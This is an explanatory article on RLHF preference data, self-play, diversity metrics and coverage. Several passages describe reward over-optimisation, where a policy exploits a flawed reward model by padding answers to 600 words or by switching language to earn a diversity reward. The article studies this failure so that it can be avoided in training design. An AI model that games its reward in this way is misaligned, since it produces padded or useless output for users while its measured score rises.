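# Self-play methods for generating diverse preference data in RLHF

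## Why does it matter which responses are compared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of on a reward formula that an engineer wrote in advance. It descends from preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011 and which infers a goal from relative judgements, such as that one behaviour was better than another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this history and explains that the change came about because success is hard to define in many tasks, and a system that maximises a poorly chosen formula often scores well without doing what its designers wanted. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training large language models.

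People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so most RLHF data consists of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Even a large dataset contains only a tiny share of the responses a language model could give, so the choice of which ones to compare limits what the model can learn from training. In self-play methods, the two responses come from the model and a copy or variant of it.

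### From prompt to trained model

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, and Lambert (2026) explains it step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. This model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy draws two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a judge, either a person or another language model, marks the one it prefers. Engineers use many such pairs to fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of the next word. The policy then generates responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts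 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out an advantage of training the policy with a separate reward model. Judges label only some of the responses, and the policy can train on many others that the reward model scores without them. The weakness is that nobody has checked those scores.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects labels to scores:

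$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when $y_1$ leads by one point and 88 per cent when it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

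The formula assumes that every response has a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert warns that measured preferences may be circular. Some self-play methods therefore use a preference model, which takes two responses and directly estimates the probability that one is preferred to the other. These methods look for an equilibrium between two competing policies instead of the highest score.

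Since the reward model only approximates what people want, the policy update includes a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model before RLHF. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the distribution of responses moves away from that of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The best policy under this objective is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which weights each response's original probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its score.

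Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, inverts that solution to calculate the scores for which a given policy would be the best one. Each score is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning step. The constant cancels because the loss uses only the difference between the two responses' scores.

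### What the labels leave open

The drawback of that cancellation is that a comparison can show that one response beat another, but not that it was good. Adding five points to every score for a prompt would leave every predicted preference the same. As Lambert notes, a judge may face two wrong answers and choose the less wrong one.

Comparisons can also leave more than one constant per prompt undetermined. Suppose a dataset only compares short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones. Adding the same amount to the scores of all the long answers, however large, would not change the fit to any label. A neural network will still score each answer, but the gap between the two groups will depend on how the network happens to generalise.

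In a hypothetical dataset, every answer is 20 to 60 words long, and judges tend to prefer longer answers because the extra words carry an explanation. A reward model that awards 0.05 points per word fits these labels well. It scores a 60-word answer two points above a 20-word one, which matches judges choosing the longer answer about 88 per cent of the time. The policy, however, can write at any length. A 600-word answer scores 30 points, 27 more than the 60-word one, although any judge would call it padded. No label contradicts that score, because the dataset contains no answers longer than 60 words.

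The KL penalty offers only limited protection against the reward model's error. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the 600-word answer against the 60-word one by $e^{27}$, or about 500 billion. Even if the reference policy wrote the 600-word answer a million times less often than the 60-word one, the trained policy would write it some 500,000 times more often. Raising $\beta$ to 10 cuts the factor to about 15, so the long answer stays rare. But this also weakens the preference that the labels did support, since the odds of the 60-word answer against the 20-word one rise by only 22 per cent instead of sevenfold. A modest number of comparisons between 60-word and 600-word answers would have corrected the reward model itself.

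In reward over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising after the responses have stopped getting better. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to poor coverage, meaning that the comparisons do not represent the responses a good policy, or its opponent, might produce. The training pairs come from the starting model, so the reward model is fairly reliable on similar responses. As the policy moves away from the starting model, the reward model has to score kinds of response that no judge has seen.

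DPO has the same problem. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that it would need an infinite dataset covering every prompt and response to be sure of reaching the best policy. Lambert describes a related symptom in which DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to behaviour that appears in no pair. Complete coverage is a worst-case requirement. A network that generalises soundly needs far less coverage, but the dataset alone is not enough to tell whether a network generalises soundly.

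### Fixed data and fresh data

The obvious remedy is to keep collecting comparisons. Offline RLHF collects them once, from models that do not change, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing implementations as offline. Online RLHF usually repeats the loop that Li, Oh and Li (2025) describe in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*: fit the reward model to all the pairs so far, update the policy against it, then draw new pairs from the updated policy for people to label. According to Xiong and colleagues, the developers of Claude and Llama 2 typically ran such rounds about once a week.

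*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, compares several schedules that differ in how often the policy changes between labels. The offline version draws every pair from the starting model. The periodic version switches to a new policy after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, each time retraining the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far. The online version adjusts both models a little after every batch.

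Collecting fresh responses keeps preference data current, but it doesn't determine which responses are compared. In the invented example, an online round would show judges the long answers, which is a clear gain, but it might still never show them a long answer beside a short one, which is the comparison that matters. If the updated policy writes only 600-word answers, both responses in every new pair are long, while both responses in every old pair are short.

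How much freshness matters in practice is less settled than the theory suggests. Lambert cites several studies in which online reinforcement learning beats DPO and its variants, but only by a very small margin. Lambert also describes two openly released models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model about fifty times smaller, so neither response came from the model being trained. They did this on the theory that the difference between the two responses matters more for learning than their origin. This theory conflicts with the case for fresh responses over which pairs are best, but it gives the choice of pairs at least as much importance.

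### Leaving variety to chance, or seeking it

A policy that collects its own data must balance exploitation, which means producing the responses that currently look best, with exploration, which means producing responses whose comparison would be most informative. The standard online loop leaves exploration to chance, because the policy samples its responses at random and two samples usually differ. Li and colleagues call this passive exploration. For instance, Asghari and colleagues sample each token (a word or piece of a word) from the five most likely candidates when they gather comparisons, because a policy that always chose the most likely token would give the same response twice.

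Sampling from the policy can yield too few examples of a good but rare style of answer. If the policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an excellent style, that style will appear about four times in a run of 200,000 prompts with two responses each. Four favourable labels may not change the reward model much, and training meanwhile reinforces whatever the policy already does often. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that passive exploration, which relies on such chance draws, can need a number of samples that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The number needed can therefore be largest when the penalty is weak, which is also when the policy has the most room to improve.

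Deliberate exploration requires some estimate of what the reward model has not yet learned. One approach, optimism, treats uncertain responses as possibly good so that the policy tries them. Another uses uncertainty to choose which pair of responses to compare. The online version of Asghari and colleagues' method draws sixteen responses to each prompt and sends two at random to the judge. A further version also models the uncertainty of the rewards and uses it to guide the selection.

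Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which responses to compare, since a reward model may be least certain about gibberish. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* identifies the difficulty as finding pairs whose uncertainty is both large and relevant to improving the policy. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates uncertainty from the comparisons already collected and gives a bonus to directions they cover thinly. With either approach, labeling an odd response uses up a label that could have helped separate the two best candidates.

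### Self-play

The term self-play comes from programs that improve at games by playing against themselves. In RLHF, it means training that compares a model's responses with those of a copy, earlier version or variant of the model. Ordinary online RLHF is a borderline case, since one policy supplies both responses. The idea becomes more useful once researchers treat the two sources as players and choose a training objective for each.

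If both players share one objective, each trains to produce responses that the judge prefers to the other's. The players improve together, so the comparisons keep pace with the model's improvement. However, this objective doesn't reward either player for being different from the other.

Researchers can instead give the players different losses. Xiong and colleagues pair a main agent, which takes the best policy under the current reward model, with an enhancer, which makes the comparison informative. The enhancer's responses need not be good, so there is great freedom in choosing them. Where the existing data already provide good coverage, they use the reference policy as the enhancer, without any active exploration. In the invented example, a reference policy that still wrote 60-word answers would supply the missing comparison with the 600-word ones.

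In a third design, one player writes the prompts and the other answers them, and the judge compares different answers to the same prompt. The variety then comes from the prompts, which the other two designs normally take from a fixed collection.

### Two meanings of "diverse preferences"

All of this concerns variety in the responses being compared, whereas "diverse preferences" often refers to differences in people's values. Suppose half of a group of raters prefer blunt answers and half prefer warm ones. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled labels gives both styles the same score and predicts that each will win 50 per cent of the time, just as it would if every rater were indifferent. To tell these cases apart, one needs to know who gave which label; collecting more varied responses will not help. Conversely, if a thousand raters from every continent compared only answers of 20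 to 60 words, their labels would leave 600-word answers untested.

Lambert discusses this second problem as one of aggregation. Theorems from social choice theory show that no way of combining preferences can satisfy every fairness criterion at once, and low accuracy across raters in RLHF data may conceal real differences in their circumstances. Experiments on exploration mostly do not address this problem. Asghari and colleagues, for example, simulate all their human labels with one reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they judge all responses, however varied, by a single pooled set of preferences.

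## How is the diversity of comparison data measured?

Preference data can vary at three levels: how much the two responses in a pair differ, how many kinds of answer the responses to one prompt include, and how many subjects the prompts cover. A dataset can be diverse at one level but not at the others. For example, if every prompt asks for a cake recipe and every pair contrasts a terse recipe with a chatty one, the responses in each pair differ greatly but nothing else varies. If 10,000 unrelated prompts each have two near-identical answers, the prompts vary widely, but the labels provide little information because judges have little basis for preferring either answer.

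A single diversity score for a whole dataset mixes variation between prompts with variation among responses to the same prompt, since answers to unrelated questions differ whatever the policy does. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) separates the two by sampling ten outputs for each prompt and scoring each group separately. The same formulas can also measure the diversity of a collection of prompts.

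### From shared words to shared meanings

The oldest measures count words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) by the total number of n-grams:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The responses "Take a short walk" and "Take a long walk" contain six two-word sequences, five of them different, so their distinct-2 is 0.83. Later work credits the metric to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), who were trying to stop chat systems from answering "I don't know" so often in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. Long texts tend to score lower because they repeat common phrases, so some researchers use a variant that adjusts for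 length and vocabulary size.

Self-BLEU measures overlap, so a lower score means more diversity. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that checks how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set $S$ against all the others and takes the average:

$$\text{self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}\big(s,\; S \setminus \{s\}\big)$$

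In the example, each response shares three of its four words and one of its three two-word sequences with the other. BLEU-2 multiplies the geometric mean of these shares by a penalty for short texts. The penalty doesn't apply here, so the score is $\sqrt{3/4 \times 1/3} = 0.5$.

Replacing "Take a long walk" with "Go for a brief stroll" raises distinct-2 to 1 and lowers self-BLEU-2 to 0, the most diverse scores possible. The new response gives the same advice as "Take a short walk", but the two share only the word "a". A paraphrase therefore scores as more different on both measures than advice to walk further.

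Self-BLEU also depends on the maximum length of the word sequences it compares. In *Texygen* (2018), the benchmark that introduced it, SeqGAN looked slightly more repetitive than TextGAN with sequences of up to two words (0.950 against 0.942), but far less repetitive with sequences of up to five (0.489 against 0.746). Set size also affects the score, because a larger set offers more chances of a match. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) compares sets of unequal size by averaging self-BLEU over 100 random subsets of equal size. Despite these problems, self-BLEU remains in use, including in work on regularised self-play.

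To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector and places texts with similar meanings close together. The most common measure is the mean distance between all pairs of vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$:

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

Chamfer distance averages each text's distance to its nearest neighbour. Another approach counts distinct answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier to decide whether each new output is functionally equivalent to an earlier one, groups equivalent outputs, and divides the number of groups by the number of outputs.

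*The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts a measure from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. The calculation starts with a matrix $K$ whose entries give the similarity between each pair of texts, with 1 on the diagonal. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

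Suppose six responses form three pairs of exact paraphrases, and the similarity measure compares only meaning. The similarity matrix $K$ then consists of three 2×2 blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of $K/6$ are $\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, 0, 0$, the entropy is $\log 3$, and the Vendi score is 3. A similarity measure based on shared words might find no overlap and give a score of 6. The score also depends on the embedding model's similarity values. If the paraphrases had a similarity of 0.5 instead of 1, the score would be 5.26.

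The following table shows the measures for four sets of six responses, assuming that paraphrases have identical embeddings and unrelated answers have a similarity of 0. If every response used different words, a word-overlap measure could give all four sets the same score.

| Six responses | Mean distance | Chamfer distance | Share of distinct meanings | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six different meanings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
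| Three pairs of paraphrases | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Five paraphrases and one other answer | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.57 |
| Six paraphrases | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Chamfer distance ranks the five paraphrases and one other answer above the three pairs, because every response in the three pairs has a twin. Mean distance has a different flaw, which is that it can rank a set with only two distinct answers above a set with six. On a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (bold), six answers spaced evenly from end to end have a mean distance of 0.47, while three copies of the most cautious answer and three of the boldest have a mean distance of 0.60.

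### Do the measures track diversity?

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding measures on three components of diversity: variety (how many categories the data contain), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, the researchers built five datasets of 10,000 items in which only that component changed, then checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. The tests used simulated vectors and sentences from Wikipedia.

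Six measures did well on all three components in the simulation, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.9, but none reached that standard on real text. Graph entropy had the highest average on real text, 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. The correlation for mean distance fell to roughly half its simulated value. Su and colleagues advise against using mean distance at all, though its performance varied with the embedding model. Their test used single English sentences, so the rankings may not hold for chat responses several paragraphs long.

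Nonsensical text is a harder test for diversity measures. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) asked language models to write sets of four sentences, each using the same few given words. They then made altered sets by paraphrasing some sentences, asking for grammatical sentences that made no sense, or shuffling the words at random. GPT-4o judged which of two sets was more diverse, and its choices matched those of trained human annotators 80.6 per cent of the time on a sample of 70 comparisons.

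Shuffling the words in sentences from GPT-4-turbo raised their diversity score based on self-BLEU from 79.5 to 96.8 out of 100. When the choice was between two low-quality sets of these sentences, self-BLEU over three-word sequences matched GPT-4o's choice only 27.6 per cent of the time, well below chance, while a Vendi score based on embeddings matched it 81.1 per cent of the time.

However, fluent nonsense could also inflate measures of meaning. Shuffling barely changed the mean embedding distance, which went from 26.8 to 27.6, but fluent nonsense raised it to 42.0. The measure was accurate, since absurd statements about the same objects do differ in meaning, but this kind of diversity is useless for training. The paraphrased sets also confirmed the oddity of Chamfer distance, which was 3.1 for two sentences with one paraphrase each but 9.5 for one sentence with two paraphrases plus an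 unrelated sentence.

A diversity measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a training target. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a policy rewarded for varied four-word sequences on mathematics problems often switched to another language or wrote about how hard the problem was. It solved fewer problems than one trained without the diversity reward. One safeguard is to measure diversity only among acceptable responses. *Control the Temperature* (2025) draws 25 answers to each problem and counts variety among the correct ones, which works where someone can check the answers.

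### Coverage and the policy's target

Even a set of sensible, varied responses may leave out the ones the policy needs to learn about. Coverage measures compare the data with the responses that a good policy would produce. The simplest is a density ratio:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the policy that produced the data. If the best policy used an excellent style half the time and the data policy used it once in 100,000 responses, the ratio would be 50,000. It would be infinite if the data policy never used that style. Theoretical guarantees usually require more data as $C$ grows.

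Nobody can calculate $C$ exactly, because it depends on the best policy, which training is meant to find. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists substitutes, such as estimated density ratios and the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples equivalent to an unevenly weighted dataset.

The largest density ratio can also overstate how poor the coverage is, since a model may learn about an unseen response from others that share its features. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) therefore compares how much the features vary under the two policies. The resulting coefficient never exceeds the largest ratio and may be far smaller.

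Some algorithms need more coverage than others. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO can fail badly under partial coverage, even if its implied scores are accurate on the training data. DPO may move probability to responses that the reference policy would never generate, and its fixed pairs don't prevent this. RLHF with a KL penalty measured on fresh samples avoids that failure because the penalty for such responses is unlimited.

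### What another comparison would add

Density ratios describe single responses, but labels depend on differences between responses. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. A comparison then gives information only about the difference $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. Adding up these differences over a dataset gives the matrix $V = \sum z z^\top$, which is their covariance apart from a scaling factor. The logarithm of its determinant, $\log\det V$, is large when the comparisons vary in every direction. One more comparison raises it by

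$$\log\det(V + zz^\top) - \log\det V = \log\big(1 + z^\top V^{-1} z\big)$$

Suppose the features are length and warmth and $V = \text{diag}(10, 1)$, so the data contain ten times as much information about length as about warmth. Comparing two more responses that differ only by one unit of length increases $\log\det V$ by $\log 1.1 = 0.095$. If they differ only by one unit of warmth, the increase is $\log 2 = 0.693$, about seven times as much.

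This measure detects missing comparisons that measures of response diversity can miss. A dataset that never compares a short answer with a long one may still contain plenty of both, so its Vendi score may be high. A feature that marks an answer as long has a difference of zero in every pair, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, state their coverage condition for rewards in terms of these differences for the same reason.

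Choosing data to maximise the log-determinant is a classical statistical method called D-optimal design. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) applies it to preference queries and notes that it also minimises the largest remaining uncertainty, $z^\top V^{-1} z$, over the available comparisons. Finding the best set exactly is hard, so *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks the comparison that increases the log-determinant most at each step. Because each extra comparison in a direction adds less than the one before, this method achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value, given a suitable starting matrix.

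The matrix $V$ does not account for how predictable each label is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. This weight is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.048 when the favourite wins 95 per cent of the time. Choosing pairs by $V$ alone can therefore use labels on large but obvious differences. The practical algorithm in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) omits this weighting to save computation. With 5 per cent of the samples, chosen actively, it still predicted preferences more accurately than random selection did with 40 per cent.

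A deep reward model has no fixed list of features, so engineers may instead train several reward models from different starting points or subsets of the data. For $K$ models, the disagreement about a pair is the variance of the score gaps $\Delta_k = r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)$:

$$u(x,y_1,y_2) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta\big)^2$$

The formula uses gaps between scores because each model's scores may include a different constant, which doesn't affect its predictions. Researchers can then ask judges to label the pairs with the most disagreement. But models trained on the same data may share a mistake. For instance, models trained only on the answers of 20 to 60 words might all score the padded 600-word answer higher and show little disagreement.

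### What a game needs from the data

Methods that use a preference model look for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can raise its chance of winning by changing only its own policy. Finding one requires data on what happens when a player changes its policy.

Suppose judges prefer style A to style B 60 per cent of the time and style C to B 70 per cent of the time, but never compare A with C. The Bradley–Terry model predicts from these results that C beats A 61 per cent of the time. A general preference model cannot infer this rate, because it allows circular preferences. In equilibrium, both players use A if A beats C 90 per cent of the time, but both use C if C beats A 90 per cent of the time.

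The standard requirement is unilateral coverage, which means the data must include the equilibrium policy against every policy that an opponent might switch to. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that unilateral coverage is enough to learn an approximate equilibrium, but covering only the equilibrium policies is not. For example, if there are 100 styles and the equilibrium always uses one of them, unilateral coverage requires comparing that style with the 99 others, while covering every pair would take 4,950 comparisons.

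*Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) writes the requirement as a density ratio. For two players who answer the same prompts under the same rules, it becomes

$$C_{\text{uni}} = \max_{\nu}\;\max_{x,y,y'} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)\,\nu(y' \mid x)}{\rho(y,y' \mid x)}$$

where $\nu$ is any opposing policy and $\rho$ is the distribution of pairs in the data. If the dataset pairs all 100 styles uniformly at random, this coefficient is 10,000. If it always pairs the equilibrium style with a random opponent, it is 100.

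The second dataset is better, but building it would require knowing the equilibrium in advance. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the assumption circular for this reason and measures coverage from a known reference policy instead. Covering every deviation may also be unnecessary. According to *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023), it is enough to cover the deviation that looks best when uncertain payoffs are estimated optimistically. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for language models, with a guarantee that adapts to whichever opponent best balances strength and coverage.

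*REBEL* (2024) extends an RLHF algorithm from single scores to general preferences, but the extension needs a much stronger coverage condition. This condition is a reason to give the second player a different policy, because two identical copies of a policy produce deviations only through random sampling.

### Diversity in a population of policies

Game theorists also measure the diversity of whole policies. In an algorithm called policy-space response oracles, each player keeps a population of policies. The algorithm finds an equilibrium among the current populations, trains a new policy to beat the opponent's equilibrium mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. Researchers often reward the new policy for being different from the existing ones, since a single counterattack could beat a whole population of near-copies.

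Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, argue that most earlier measures of this difference can reward a policy for losing on purpose. Those measures describe each policy by its results against the current opponents. They favor policies that widen the range of results mixtures of the population can achieve, even when the added results are deliberate losses.

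Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the only current opponent always plays rock. A population that can play rock or paper gets results from 0 to 1. A population that can play paper or resign gets results from −1 to 1, so it looks more diverse. But its best mixture is to always play paper, which loses every round to scissors. The first population can play rock a third of the time and paper otherwise, which limits its average loss to a third of a point per round against any opponent.

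Yao and colleagues propose measuring the policy hull instead, which is the set of all mixtures of the policies in the population. They judge a population by its exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win against its least exploitable mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, this is 1 for a population that only has rock, 1/3 for rock and paper, and 0 for all three. Extending the hull can never make a population more exploitable, and exploitability reaches zero exactly when the hull contains an equilibrium. But extending the hull doesn't always make the population stronger, as when the added policy always resigns.

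No one can calculate exploitability exactly for a language model, as they can for rock-paper-scissors, because a model has too many possible responses. In self-play for RLHF, too, an opponent that writes unusual but poor responses may add variety without revealing any weakness in the main policy.

### Which pairs improve training?

Two studies from 2025 tested measures of usefulness by training on the pairs that scored highest. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, draw several responses to a prompt and estimate the probability of preferring each response to each of the others. The preference variance is the variance of these probabilities:

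$$\text{PVar}[x] = \text{Var}_{\,y_i, y_j \sim \pi}\big[P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)\big]$$

Preference variance is 0 when every contest is even and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when every contest has a certain winner. It therefore measures something very different from variety. Five unrelated poems of equal quality have a Vendi score of 5 but a preference variance of 0. Three copies of a good answer and two of a bad one have a Vendi score of 1.96 and a preference variance of 0.15.

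Guo and colleagues prove that DPO's gradient, which sets the size of its training updates, cannot exceed a constant times the cube root of the preference variance. DPO therefore learns little from prompts with very low variance. However, cutting the variance by a factor of 125 lowers the bound only fivefold, and high variance allows large updates but doesn't guarantee them.

Guo and colleagues used an external reward model to score five responses to each prompt in two prompt collections. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the half of the prompts whose scores varied most, the half whose scores varied least, or a random half. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers and a statistical correction removes its preference for long ones. Models trained on the high-variance half scored higher than those trained on the random half for both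 models and both collections, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, they scored 1.2 to 2.4 points higher, but training on the low-variance half also gave better results than the random half in two of the four cases.

Guo and colleagues also tested the existing labels in UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 prompts. Training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for all the data and 24.8 per cent before training. They describe these labels as human, although UltraFeedback's creators presented it as a dataset of AI feedback. They did not compare the result with training on a random tenth, so some of the gain over the full dataset may come from using less data.

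Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, address a conflict between two common rules. One favours pairs with a large explicit margin, where a reward model gives the two responses very different scores. The other favours a small implicit margin, where the policy itself barely distinguishes them. Since both margins are often large or small together, the rules can give opposite advice about the same pair. Huang and colleagues subtract one from the other:

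$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big| - \big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ is the score implied by the policy's probabilities. The value is high for pairs in which one response clearly outscores the other under $r$ but not yet under $\hat r_\theta$.

The absolute values keep a pair from scoring high just because the reward model and the policy prefer different answers. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points and the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the pair would score 11.7 and look extremely useful. With them, it scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. The drawback is that the measure also gives low scores to pairs where the reward model is right and the policy is confidently wrong.

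On AlpacaEval, training on the 40 per cent of pairs with the highest $M_{AP}$ beat training on a random 40 per cent by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points for Gemma 2 9B. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Huang and colleagues then tried self-play. They started from 10,000 prompts, had the model rewrite them and answer the new ones, and added 10,000 new pairs. With DPO, choosing the new pairs by $M_{AP}$ instead of the explicit margin alone raised Llama's length-corrected win rate from 40.0 to 42.8 per cent, but adding 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts instead gave 42.7 per cent. The gap was larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. There, the new pairs gave 43.8 per cent and the ordinary prompts gave 35.8 per cent.

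These measures capture something different from ensemble disagreement or the log-determinant. A large explicit margin means the reward model already strongly prefers one answer, so training on the pair may change the policy a lot and the reward model not at all. In the main experiments of both studies, the reward model that helped select the pairs also labeled them. If it overrated the padded 600-word answer, both measures could rate a comparison between that answer and a good 60-word one as highly useful. A human label would correct the error, but a label from the same reward model would pass it on to the policy.

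## What comparisons arise when both players share one objective?

When both players train to produce the response the judge prefers, any variety in the resulting pairs comes from this contest, the reference policy or random sampling. Four methods from 2024 established the approach. Their experiments used models far weaker than today's, but later methods still build on how they generated pairs.

### The preference game

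Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from policy $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. The judge picks one response from each pair, so $P(\pi' \succ \pi) = 1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The payoffs always sum to one, and any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. A player that must be ready for any opponent solves

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

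The inner minimum is a candidate policy's win rate against the opponent that beats it most often. The outer maximum selects the candidate for which this win rate is highest. No policy can guarantee winning more than 50 per cent of the time, because an opponent could copy it. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, some policy guarantees 50 per cent. When both players use this policy, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Social choice theorists call the policy the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner.

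The rules are the same for both players, so one model can play both sides. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves this by considering two copies of a policy that learn by the same rule. Each copy faces an identical opponent, so both receive the same learning signal, make the same update and remain identical, which makes the second copy unnecessary. Removing it saves memory and avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, but two responses to the same prompt then differ only through random sampling.

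### When the equilibrium is varied

Suppose there are three possible responses, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. If a player always plays A, an opponent can play C and win 70 per cent of the time, and always playing B or C has the same weakness. If a player mixes all three equally, every response wins against that mixture with probability $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5$, so an opponent gains nothing by switching. This mixture is the only equilibrium, and two responses drawn independently from it differ two-thirds of the time.

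Pooled preferences can be circular even if no individual rater's preferences are. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three equally large groups of raters. One group always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, another $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third $y_3$ to $y_2$, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. When the groups are pooled, $y_2$ beats $y_1$, $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and $y_3$ beats $y_2$, each two-thirds of the time.

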